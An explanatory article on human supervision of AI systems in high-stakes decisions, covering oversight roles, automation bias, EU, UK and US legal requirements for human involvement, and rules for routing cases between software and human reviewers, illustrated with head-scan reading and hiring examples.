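# Human-in-the-loop supervision of AI systems: monitoring, quality control and intervention in high-stakes decisions

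## What human supervision of a working AI system involves

Human supervision of an AI system means that an organisation assigns people to watch the system in use, check its outputs and step in when something goes wrong. Laws and research papers usually call this human oversight. A radiologist may supervise software that reads scans, a hiring manager may supervise software that scores recorded job interviews, and an air traffic controller may supervise software that predicts collisions. Supervision begins once the system is running on real cases, unlike the pre-release testing done by the provider, the organisation that builds the system. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, does most of the daily work.

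Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define supervision as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and outputs, and intervening when risks call for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a person's presence alone is not enough. Their framework grew out of a week-long seminar in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, attended by specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records the discussions. The framework is conceptual. Gaube, Langer and colleagues used it to describe hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and the reading of head scans, but they did not measure whether organisations that adopt it catch more errors.

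Emergency head scans are a good example of what human supervision involves. After a fall or a suspected stroke, doctors often order a computed tomography (CT) scan to look for bleeding inside the skull, which can be fatal and spreads mostly in the first 6 to 24 hours. AI products now analyze these scans within minutes, mark suspicious areas and give a probability of bleeding. Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025), in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, followed three such products across 67 Moscow hospitals, where radiologists wrote the reports and could consult the software.

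### Where the practice comes from

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning.

In aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, the person's job is to watch automatic controls and prevent harm. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that this job is odd, because engineers install an automatic controller that does the work better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the work. The European Data Protection Supervisor reprints the passage in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Bainbridge concluded that the operator cannot check the machine's steps as they happen and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

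In machine learning, "human-in-the-loop" has a milder sense. People label data or correct outputs, and engineers use these labels and corrections to train the system. Sometimes the system selects the examples for which its predictions are least certain and sends them to a person to label.

Weapons policy made the vocabulary more precise. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch classified robotic weapons by the human's role. A human-in-the-loop weapon uses force only on a person's command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires by itself, while an operator watches and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does so without any human input. The report also counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, on the ground that the supervision was too limited to matter. The same concern applies to human supervision in hospitals and offices.

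### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must act before an AI system's output takes effect. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. A person is on the loop, rather than in it, if the system would still produce a decision in their absence.

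A program that carries out its suggestion only if a person approves can look the same as one that does so unless a person objects within thirty seconds, because both may show the same message to the same employee. If the employee is away, the first program waits and the second goes ahead.

A single product can also put a radiologist both in the loop and on the loop. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a device category for software that sorts scans by urgency or alerts a clinician but gives no other information from the image. If the software reorders the queue without anyone's approval, clinicians are on the loop for that decision, provided someone is watching the queue. The radiologist is in the loop for the diagnosis, which still requires a radiologist to read the scan and sign the report.

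The order of the queue affects how soon a radiologist reads an urgent scan. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite figures from emergency departments in which the average time from ordering a CT scan to the final report was 5.9 hours, although reading a head scan takes about 8 to 14 minutes. A scan with a bleed that the software failed to flag could therefore wait for hours behind scans that it flagged wrongly, and even a radiologist who reads every scan correctly would reach that patient late.

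A person who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without thinking, is in the loop but is not supervising the system. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene. They argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than an inattentive person in the loop, which bears on how to interpret the oversight duty in the European Union's AI Act. They base this argument on the structure of the two roles and offer no trial comparing them.

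### From noticing a problem to acting on it

Gaube and colleagues describe supervision as a repeating cycle of four steps: monitor, assess risk, decide, intervene. A supervisor might follow this cycle when, for example, the software marks a bright patch on a head scan as a bleed.

The radiologist monitors the software by comparing its mark with the image, the patient's history and any earlier scans. It helps to know what tends to cause errors. Calcium deposits and tumours can look like blood, and errors are more likely if the patient moved during the scan or recently had brain surgery. In this case, the marked patch looks like calcium.

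Next, the radiologist judges the risk of leaving the false alarm uncorrected. The patient may get treatment they do not need, or a neurosurgeon may be called in unnecessarily. The radiologist also has to weigh their own confidence, which may be lower at the end of a crowded shift. This step is separate from noticing the error because some errors hardly matter, such as when the software outlines only part of a large bleed that the radiologist has already seen.

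The radiologist then decides whether to accept the report the software drafted, override it by correcting it, or ask a colleague for a second opinion. If the same mistake keeps turning up, the radiologist may also tell the people who maintain the software. Each intervention changes what needs to be monitored, so the cycle starts again.

A radiologist can catch the software's false alarms more easily than its missed bleeds, because a false alarm marks the spot to check. When the software misses a bleed, the radiologist has to find it unaided, on a scan that the software has in effect called normal.

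### What a supervisor needs

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, which means picking out a meaningful cue from background noise. For this to work, the relevant information must be available, and the supervisor must notice it and interpret it correctly.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports that hospitals commonly leave radiology AI unmonitored once it is in use, and that commercial products give no access to their inner workings. The team trained five other models to look for bleeding, ran them beside a commercial product on 2,919 scans, and counted how many agreed with it. The product was wrong on 138 of the 1,617 scans where all five agreed with it (about one in twelve), and on 454 of the 1,302 where at least one disagreed (about one in three). Disagreement is thus a useful sign that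 a scan needs closer review, but agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because very faint bleeds and close lookalikes led all the models to the same error.

Whether a supervisor notices a problem depends on the screen, the time allowed and the number of alarms. In the Moscow sample, 293 of the software's 1,349 flags were false. When more than a fifth of alarms are false, people may well stop giving each one their full attention.

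A supervisor can misinterpret a cue even when it is in plain view. A highlighted region looks convincing whether or not it is right, and a probability of 90% means little if the software is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities do not match how often it is right. Supervisors may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation. The formal definition, quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, covers errors of omission, such as overlooking a bleed because the software did not flag it, and errors of commission, such as reporting a bleed because the software wrongly flagged one.

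To intervene, a supervisor must be able to act, and a workable action must exist. Ability includes authority as well as skill, and skill can fade with disuse. In Poland's job centres between 2014 and 2019, advisers had the formal power to override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories of support. The EDPS recounts that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers under such managers could see a mistake and still be unable to correct it. Langer and colleagues record an argument by Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz at the Dagstuhl seminar that a supervisor also needs "fitting intentions", meaning a real aim of reducing risk.

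A radiologist can disregard an AI tool's output in seconds but cannot retrain the vendor's model. Suspending the tool for the whole hospital may be possible, but the hospital would lose its help with urgent cases. Sometimes nothing can be done in the moment. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to correct it. A person can still supervise the braking in a sense, by adjusting its sensitivity in advance.

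### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

A radiologist who sees one patient at a time can miss faults that show only across many patients. For example, the software may become less accurate after the hospital buys a new scanner. This is a case of drift, a change in a system's inputs or accuracy after it is put to use. The software may also do worse for one group of patients. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide supervision into layers, each with its own cycle of monitoring and intervention.

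| Layer | Who does it in a hospital | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reporting radiologist | The output for one patient | Ignore or correct it, or call for urgent help |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Error patterns across many scans | Recalibrate or retrain the software, restrict it or suspend it |
| Compliance | Compliance officers and regulators | Audits, incident reports and departures from approved use | Order retraining, restrict use or withdraw approval |

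For systemic oversight, the Moscow project had experts review a random sample of 80 scans per product every month. They found that one product became better at recognising scans without bleeding the longer it was in service, while the other two showed no such trend. A single radiologist could not have seen this pattern while reporting scans. These reviews come too late to help the patients whose scans are sampled, so they can only improve care for later patients.

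Compliance officers check whether the hospital is following the law, its contracts and the conditions under which regulators approved the software. They might stop a use that falls outside those conditions even if the outputs look accurate.

The layers of supervision depend on people telling one another what they find. If a radiologist corrects twenty false flags without reporting them, the patients are protected but the safety team doesn't learn about the fault. Adding supervisors does not solve this by itself. In their hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found that naming two supervisors could blur who was responsible for what. More than one layer is still useful, because the radiologist who supervises the software also works with it all day. Baum and Laux argue that someone outside that routine can supply the critical distance the radiologist may lose.

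### What counts as success

The framework offers three standards of success, each more demanding than the one before: handover, error detection and synergy.

Handover means a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. If a network fault stops a scan from reaching the software, for example, the radiologist reads it unaided. This is easy enough if the radiologist knows about the fault, but they may miss it if "no bleeding found" and "not analysed" look the same on the screen.

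Error detection means that the supervisor recognises wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. In the Moscow data, experts checked 3,409 scans, of which 1,101 showed bleeding. The software missed 45 of the bleeds and raised 293 false alarms, and the radiologists' reports were right in all 338 cases. But the experts who settled the correct answers could see the radiologists' conclusions as well as the software's results, which may have drawn them towards the radiologists' view.

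Synergy is a higher standard, which requires the supervisor and the system together to do better than either would alone. To meet it, the supervisor must correct the system when it is wrong and rely on it when it is right. The radiologists missed 12 bleeds, all of which the software had flagged. Khoruzhaya and colleagues could not explain why the radiologists had not used those flags. They also had no comparison group of radiologists working without the software, so their figures cannot show whether it helped. They cite another study, in similar conditions, that found no significant difference in accuracy with an AI assistant (99.2%) and without one (99.5%).

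The missing comparison also weakens the result on error detection, because consulting the software was optional in Moscow. A radiologist who never opened its results could have written the same 338 correct reports by reading the scans well, and would have had no flag to catch the other 12.

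## Where the law requires a person to take part

The hospitals let the Moscow radiologists choose whether to consult the software, but several laws now specify what part a person must take. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to build systems that people can supervise, and deployers to appoint suitable people to supervise them. Data protection law in the EU and the UK focuses on whether a person had a real part in making the decision. Some US states allow only a clinician to refuse health cover.

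### Supervision under the EU AI Act

The Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software used in hiring, education, credit, policing, migration and the courts, as well as AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

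Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider may build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the provision as amended to July 2026, lists what the system must enable a supervisor to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
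- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

Everything on the list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". None of it requires anyone to approve each output before it takes effect, so Article 14 on its face allows a person to be on the loop as well as in the loop.

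The rule for remote biometric identification is stricter. If a face recognition system matches someone in a crowd to a name on a list, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One of them may be the operator, according to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act. "Separately" suggests that the second person should do more than countersign the first person's answer, though the article is not explicit about this. The article also makes a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the two-person check does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to someone losing their liberty.

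Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think Articles 14 and 26 divide responsibility badly. Only the provider has an express duty to make supervisors aware of automation bias, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where workload, training and staffing affect it. The provider controls little beyond the design of the system, its screens and its instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read the two articles together as requiring deployers to address the causes they control as well. They call this reading plausible but concede that Article 26 never mentions automation bias.

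They also point to a gap in the definition of high-risk. A provider can decide for itself that a system in one of the listed fields poses no significant risk, for instance because it only supports a person's judgement, and Article 14 then does not apply. But such a system may still sway a person who relies on it too much, which is the problem Article 14 describes. The gap is narrower for software that profiles individuals, because the Act always treats it as high-risk when it is used in a listed field.

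No one has to comply with these duties yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them a few days before that date. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm White & Case, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The delay gives businesses time to apply technical standards, many of which are still unfinished. The amendment also softened a duty to train staff, so organisations must now support the development of "AI literacy" among their employees rather than ensure it.

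### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

An older EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a benefit or an online loan application. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that limited the use of automated processing in court decisions. European data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

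An organisation may still fully automate the decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. In these cases, the law requires human review only after the decision and on request. Tighter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

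Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and under the authorities' guidelines a decision still counts as such if an employee merely rubber-stamps a score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a debt and sells the scores to lenders. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, Article 22 might have covered neither company, because the agency only supplied a number and an employee of the bank made the decision.

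Laux and Ruschemeier stress that this can be true even if the bank employee has real power to decide otherwise. The test is how far the score determines the outcome in practice. They conclude that a company could meet all the AI Act's oversight duties, with trained supervisors who know about automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. The judgment does not define "strongly". It is also very hard for an outsider to prove whether a person or the machine made a given decision.

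The Dutch data protection authority imposed the largest recent penalty, fining Uber €824,990,000 over the deactivation of drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's system automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, reports the Dutch authority's view that no human took part in these decisions. Uber has appealed. In a news report carried by Euronext, it said that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief.

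### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now let software make a significant decision alone, provided that it informs the person affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The main exception is still sensitive data, which a fully automated decision may use only with explicit consent or, under further conditions, for reasons of substantial public interest.

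These safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. An employer that claims such involvement therefore avoids them. If the claim is false, nobody has considered the applicant's case, and the applicant is not offered the chance to ask for a person to review it.

Much depends, then, on what "meaningful" means. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sets out criteria in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The person should:

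- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data behind the decision.

The review must happen for every decision, before the organisation applies it. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count either, since the designer works before any particular case arises. The ICO also wants organisations to record what the person did.

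The guidance was still a draft in early December 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO has listed the final version for winter 2026. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising published on 13 November, describes both the guidance on automated decisions and a code of practice as forthcoming. The criteria may therefore change, but the statutory test they interpret is already law.

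### One rejected applicant

Suppose an employer's software scores job applications and marks one "reject". A hiring manager clicks "approve" to confirm the rejection, and the applicant gets an email. Under the ICO's draft, this is plainly a decision, because the software evaluated personal information instead of applying a simple rule set by a person. It is also significant, because it affects someone's chance of a job. The remaining question is whether the manager's click was meaningful.

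The person must first be involved early enough to affect the decision. If the software sends its rejections overnight and the manager sees the list in the morning, she is involved too late. If the emails wait for her, she must also be able to change the result. Restoring an applicant to the list achieves nothing if the software has already given away every interview slot. She also needs real authority, not just formal power. The Polish job centre advisers whose managers discouraged overrides had formal power over the algorithm's result, but would have struggled to meet this criterion.

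The last two criteria concern what she knows. She should understand what the score measures and where it tends to go wrong, for example if it is too low for people who have taken a career break. She also has to look at the application. A manager who sees only a name, a score of 41 and a red label cannot take the relevant data into account, however careful she is. If she reads 20 of 200 applications and approves the other 180 rejections in one click, those 180 applicants have had a solely automated decision.

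The draft contains a similar case that passes. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. This review is easier than the one in the hiring example because arrival times are facts the manager can read for herself. A suitability score is already a judgement, so she would have to examine the evidence behind it to form her own.

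If the hiring manager's click fails the test, the rejection can still be lawful in the UK, but the employer has to provide the safeguards, starting with telling the applicant what happened. In the EU, the same rejection would be prohibited unless one of the three exceptions applied. Even if the manager read every application, the decision might still fall under Article 22 if in practice she nearly always followed the score.

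Many employers seem to be in this position without realising it. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that many described their recruitment tools as decision support, although often the tools were in effect making the decisions, with no meaningful human involvement. The employers took part voluntarily, so the finding does not show how common the problem is nationally.

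Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took up the same weakness in September 2026. Crick (2026) reports in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee concluded that the mere presence of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need enough time, and permission to act on that view.

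The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also argues that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to identify risks. It recommends that the government introduce an AI Bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses, but these recommendations have no legal force.

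### Laws that name who must decide

Several US states have taken a simpler approach to health insurance by naming the profession that must make the decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars an insurer's AI tool from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision and consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history. A 2025 Texas law prohibits automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each of these denials individually and use independent medical judgement.

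These laws protect patients only from automated denials, so software may still approve a request by itself. They are easier to apply than a general test of "meaningful" involvement because anyone can check whether a licensed clinician signed the denial. But the signature does not show how the clinician reached the decision, so a doctor who signs without opening the file breaks the California rule but may leave the same record as one who read every page.

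California is also adopting a general test. Rijo notes that its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from January 2027. Under these rules, human involvement counts only if the person can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the ICO's list. A Malaysian proposal would let people have a decision reviewed by someone with the competence and power to reverse it. Since March 2026, Vietnam has prohibited anyone from blocking or switching off the means of human control over AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026).

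### Ben Green's objection and the replies to it

All these laws are based on the assumption that a suitable person with the right powers will catch the system's errors. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, disputes this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required meaningful human involvement.

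One of Green's two objections is that people cannot reliably do the job. The experiments he surveys suggest that people often fail to tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice, and that training and explanations do not dependably fix this. If so, defining "meaningful" more strictly would not make people able to do the job.

The other objection is that the policies do harm even when everyone follows them. An agency may want to use an algorithm that is too inaccurate or too controversial to run alone. It can then add a human reviewer and present the algorithm as safe without fixing it. When a bad decision comes to light, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line employee who approved it, even though that employee did not choose the system and had little chance of spotting the error.

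Green would therefore shift the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then need a chance to review this justification through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead. A public employer using the hiring software described above would need evidence that managers in that position do correct wrongful rejections, and having a manager in place would not be enough. Green wrote about governments, and it would be hard to apply the requirement of democratic approval to a private company.

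One reply is that people can do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several other roles, and a person may be there to justify a decision, to answer for it, or to slow the process down. A manager who rarely corrects the software might still be useful to a rejected applicant who wants an explanation. This weakens Green's first objection, since a person with a poor record at catching errors could still serve a purpose. It is a weaker reply to his second, because someone who has to answer for decisions they cannot effectively check is in the position he warns about.

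Johann Laux, in an article on "institutionalised distrust" (2024), argues that an institution's incentives and capacity, not just the individual reviewer, help determine whether oversight is real or ceremonial. On this view, poor results may reflect badly organised work more than fixed human limits, and better arrangements could improve them. Green's burden of proof would require agencies to test this empirical claim.

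Laux and Ruschemeier look for an answer within the AI Act, which is, as far as they know, the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Its drafters therefore did not assume that supervisors are infallible. But the Act requires only that supervisors be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias, and a provider might try to meet this requirement by putting a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the measures expected of providers, and ideally of deployers, would change as the evidence does.

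They acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce. A single wrong approval does not prove automation bias, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the AI. Showing bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and re-enacting the process as an experiment for a court case would cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and records such as the time spent on each decision.

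It may not even be clear which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which hiring software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%. The employer might reasonably think a difference of one person proves nothing, and EU discrimination law does not settle such cases by a fixed ratio. If the supervisor lets the result stand, it is hard to say whether she deferred to the software or judged correctly.

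Pushing too hard against automation bias can also cause errors. A provider worried about liability could design its product to cast doubt on its own outputs, and supervisors would then reject more of the correct ones. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may deliberately favour this kind of error because it at least keeps the decision with a person. That choice would harm an applicant whom the software had rightly recommended but a wary manager turned down.

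The difficulties of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe are, if anything, a reason to test oversight before a system goes into use, as Green proposes. At that stage an organisation can give its reviewers many cases with known answers and see how they do, whereas a court can only look back at one disputed decision. Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing each oversight arrangement in this way could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that European lawmakers or standards bodies will want to require it for every high-risk system, because of the cost.

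## Choosing which cases go to a person

Few organisations have enough reviewers to review every case carefully, so many let the system settle some cases alone and send the rest to people. The routing rule determines which cases get human review, and in the UK it can also determine who is entitled to the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

Systems usually route cases by confidence, keeping those with nearly certain scores and passing the uncertain ones to a person. But the best cut-off depends on how well people would do on the same cases, which can't be worked out from a confidence score alone.

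### The rule

Suppose a system classifies statements as true or false and gives each one a probability x of being true. The rule requires x to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements given 0.8 are true. If the system decides alone, it picks the more likely answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), the larger of the two. At x = 0.8 it answers "true" and is right 80% of the time. At x = 0.1 it answers "false" and is right 90% of the time. At x = 0.5 either answer is right half the time.

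Suppose a person sees x, looks into the statement and decides. Let V(x) be the probability that this person is right. If accuracy is all that matters, the case should go to the person whenever V(x) is higher than max(x, 1 − x).

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; working paper, revised August 2026) shows that V is all a designer needs to know about the people involved. Reviewers may distrust the system, or put in less effort when its prediction seems certain, but these habits matter only through their effect on V. The result assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or how the designer arrived at it.

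A perfectly rational reviewer's accuracy would never fall below max(x, 1 − x), because the reviewer could always copy the system's answer and would depart from it only for a good reason. With such reviewers, automating a case could save time but could not improve accuracy. Automation improves accuracy only if people fail to make full use of the information the system gives them.

### A test with fact-checkers

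In July 2024 Agarwal and colleagues paid 1,501 US adults to check 30 statements each. The statements came from a database of claims written from Wikipedia and labelled true or false by annotators. For each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. GPT-4o was then one of OpenAI's leading models, and it had no internet access. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and giving more accurate probabilities improved their chance of winning $20. To calibrate the model, the researchers sorted its raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true.

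Participants judged 73.5% of the statements correctly, and the model alone would have judged 73.3% correctly, but the gap between them was large in some cases. At x = 0.5, participants were right 62% of the time, against 50% for the model. At x = 0.81, they were right about 79% of the time and would have done better by copying the model. The two accuracy curves cross at x = 0.33 and x = 0.69, so the best rule sends a statement to a person if x lies between those values and otherwise lets the model decide. People would then handle a little under half of the statements.

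*A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) used these results to predict how accurate several arrangements would be. The researchers preregistered the list of arrangements and then tested them on 2,000 new participants.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI advice | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with AI advice | 73.5% | 72.3% |
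| The model settles confident cases, people decide the rest without advice | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| The model settles confident cases, people decide the rest with advice | 75.1% | 74.9% |

A fifth arrangement, which showed people one of only three probabilities (roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true"), did as well as showing the exact figure. All five predictions came within 1.6 percentage points of the measured result. The largest miss was for people working without advice, who did better than predicted. This is probably because statements that are easy for the model are also somewhat easier for people, which the assumption behind V does not allow for.

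The best mix beat the model alone by only 1.6 points, but it took people much less time than deciding everything with advice. The average fell from about 45 seconds per statement to about 20, counting the statements nobody had to read.

Advice made almost no difference on the cases that reached a person, presumably because the system's advice is not very informative when its confidence is low. In a task like this one, an organisation could hide the score from its reviewers with almost no loss of accuracy, which might be worth doing if it worries that the score will sway them.

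### Why people fell short of the model's advice

Participants' mistakes came mostly from overconfidence in their own evidence. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false and 16% of those they called certainly true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how participants combined their own evidence with the model's probability. By this estimate, correcting participants' overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the model would have added only 0.1. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model's probability indicated certainty than when it was 0.5, but this seems to have done little harm to their judgement.

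An earlier study of professional radiologists, by a team that included Agarwal and Moehring, found the reverse. The radiologists judged their own ability fairly well but gave the AI too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own skill and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This explanation is only a hypothesis, but the contrast between the findings is a good reason not to borrow thresholds from another workplace. A hospital would have to estimate V from its own radiologists' decisions on cases where it later learned the right answer.

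### What a better model changes

Because V describes the people, the researchers could replace the model without rerunning the experiment. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, assess 5,000 of the statements with web search. It judged 86.4% of them correctly.

The best rule would still send 13.9% of statements to a person, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. But the benefit shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.4, because most of these statements lie near the edge of the band, where people and the model do about equally well. On this task, requiring a person to decide every case with Sol's advice would give a predicted accuracy of 83.0%, which is 3.4 points lower than Sol alone.

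These figures assume that people would treat a probability of 0.9 from Sol the same way they treated 0.9 from GPT-4o. If people relied more on the stronger model, V would rise for confident cases and the 3.4-point gap would narrow.

### When one error costs more than another

The discussion so far has treated all mistakes as equally bad. In medicine, missing a disease is usually far worse than raising a false alarm, and this difference can completely change which cases should go to a person. Agarwal and colleagues note that their method also works for goals other than accuracy, as long as V measures success in the same terms.

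Suppose a hospital lets software decide, without a radiologist, whether some head scans show a bleed. The hospital considers a missed bleed 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and using the radiologist's time on one scan a tenth as bad as a false alarm. The radiologist catches 90% of bleeds and raises a false alarm on 4% of clear scans. For one particular scan, the software estimates a 2% probability of a bleed.

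Judged on accuracy alone, the software should keep the scan. It would report "no bleed" and be right 98% of the time, while the radiologist would be right about 96% of the time. The expected costs, measured in false alarms, are very different:

- The software reports "no bleed": 0.02 × 50 = 1.00
- The software raises the alarm: 0.98 × 1 = 0.98
- The radiologist reads the scan: (0.02 × 0.10 × 50) + (0.98 × 0.04 × 1) + 0.10 ≈ 0.24

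The radiologist should therefore read it. With these numbers, the radiologist should read scans with a probability between about 0.3% and 14%. The software can clear scans below that range. It should raise the alarm immediately for scans above it, so a rule that sent the radiologist only scans near 50% would select the wrong ones.

The example is simplified, since a real radiologist's error rates would vary with the score. It also depends heavily on the figure of 50, which is a judgement about how bad a missed bleed is and can't be derived from data on the software's accuracy.

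### Learning to defer

V(x) is an average over all cases with the same score, and those cases can differ greatly. Suppose two head scans both get x = 0.5. One is blurred because the patient moved, and a radiologist can't interpret it any better than the software can. The other shows a bright patch that the radiologist can identify as an old calcium deposit by looking at last year's scan. Routing by confidence handles both scans the same way, though a radiologist can help only with the second.

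Learning to defer trains a system to choose which cases to pass to a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) credits the basic method to Madras and colleagues (2018) and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020). For each past case, the training data must contain the correct answer and the answer a person gave. If the system answers a case itself, it incurs a penalty of 1 when it is wrong. If it passes the case on, it incurs a fixed penalty c for the person's time, plus 1 when the person is wrong. Training adjusts the classifier and the deferral rule together to minimize the total penalty.

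An ideal version would pass on a case whenever

P(person is right | case) − c > P(system is right | case).

This is the earlier comparison between V(x) and max(x, 1 − x), but it uses everything the system can detect about the case instead of a single score. Training the two parts together also lets the classifier specialize in the cases it will keep. A later variant leaves the classifier unchanged and trains only the part that decides when to defer, which would suit a hospital that cannot retrain a vendor's product.

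The method needs a lot of information about the reviewers. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), which studies how to choose among several experts, assumes that the experts' answers on the training cases have been recorded. Its analysis does not cover missing answers, unavailable experts or experts whose behaviour changes. Real reviewers get tired, improve with practice and leave. Researchers have begun to work on this problem, for example in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026).

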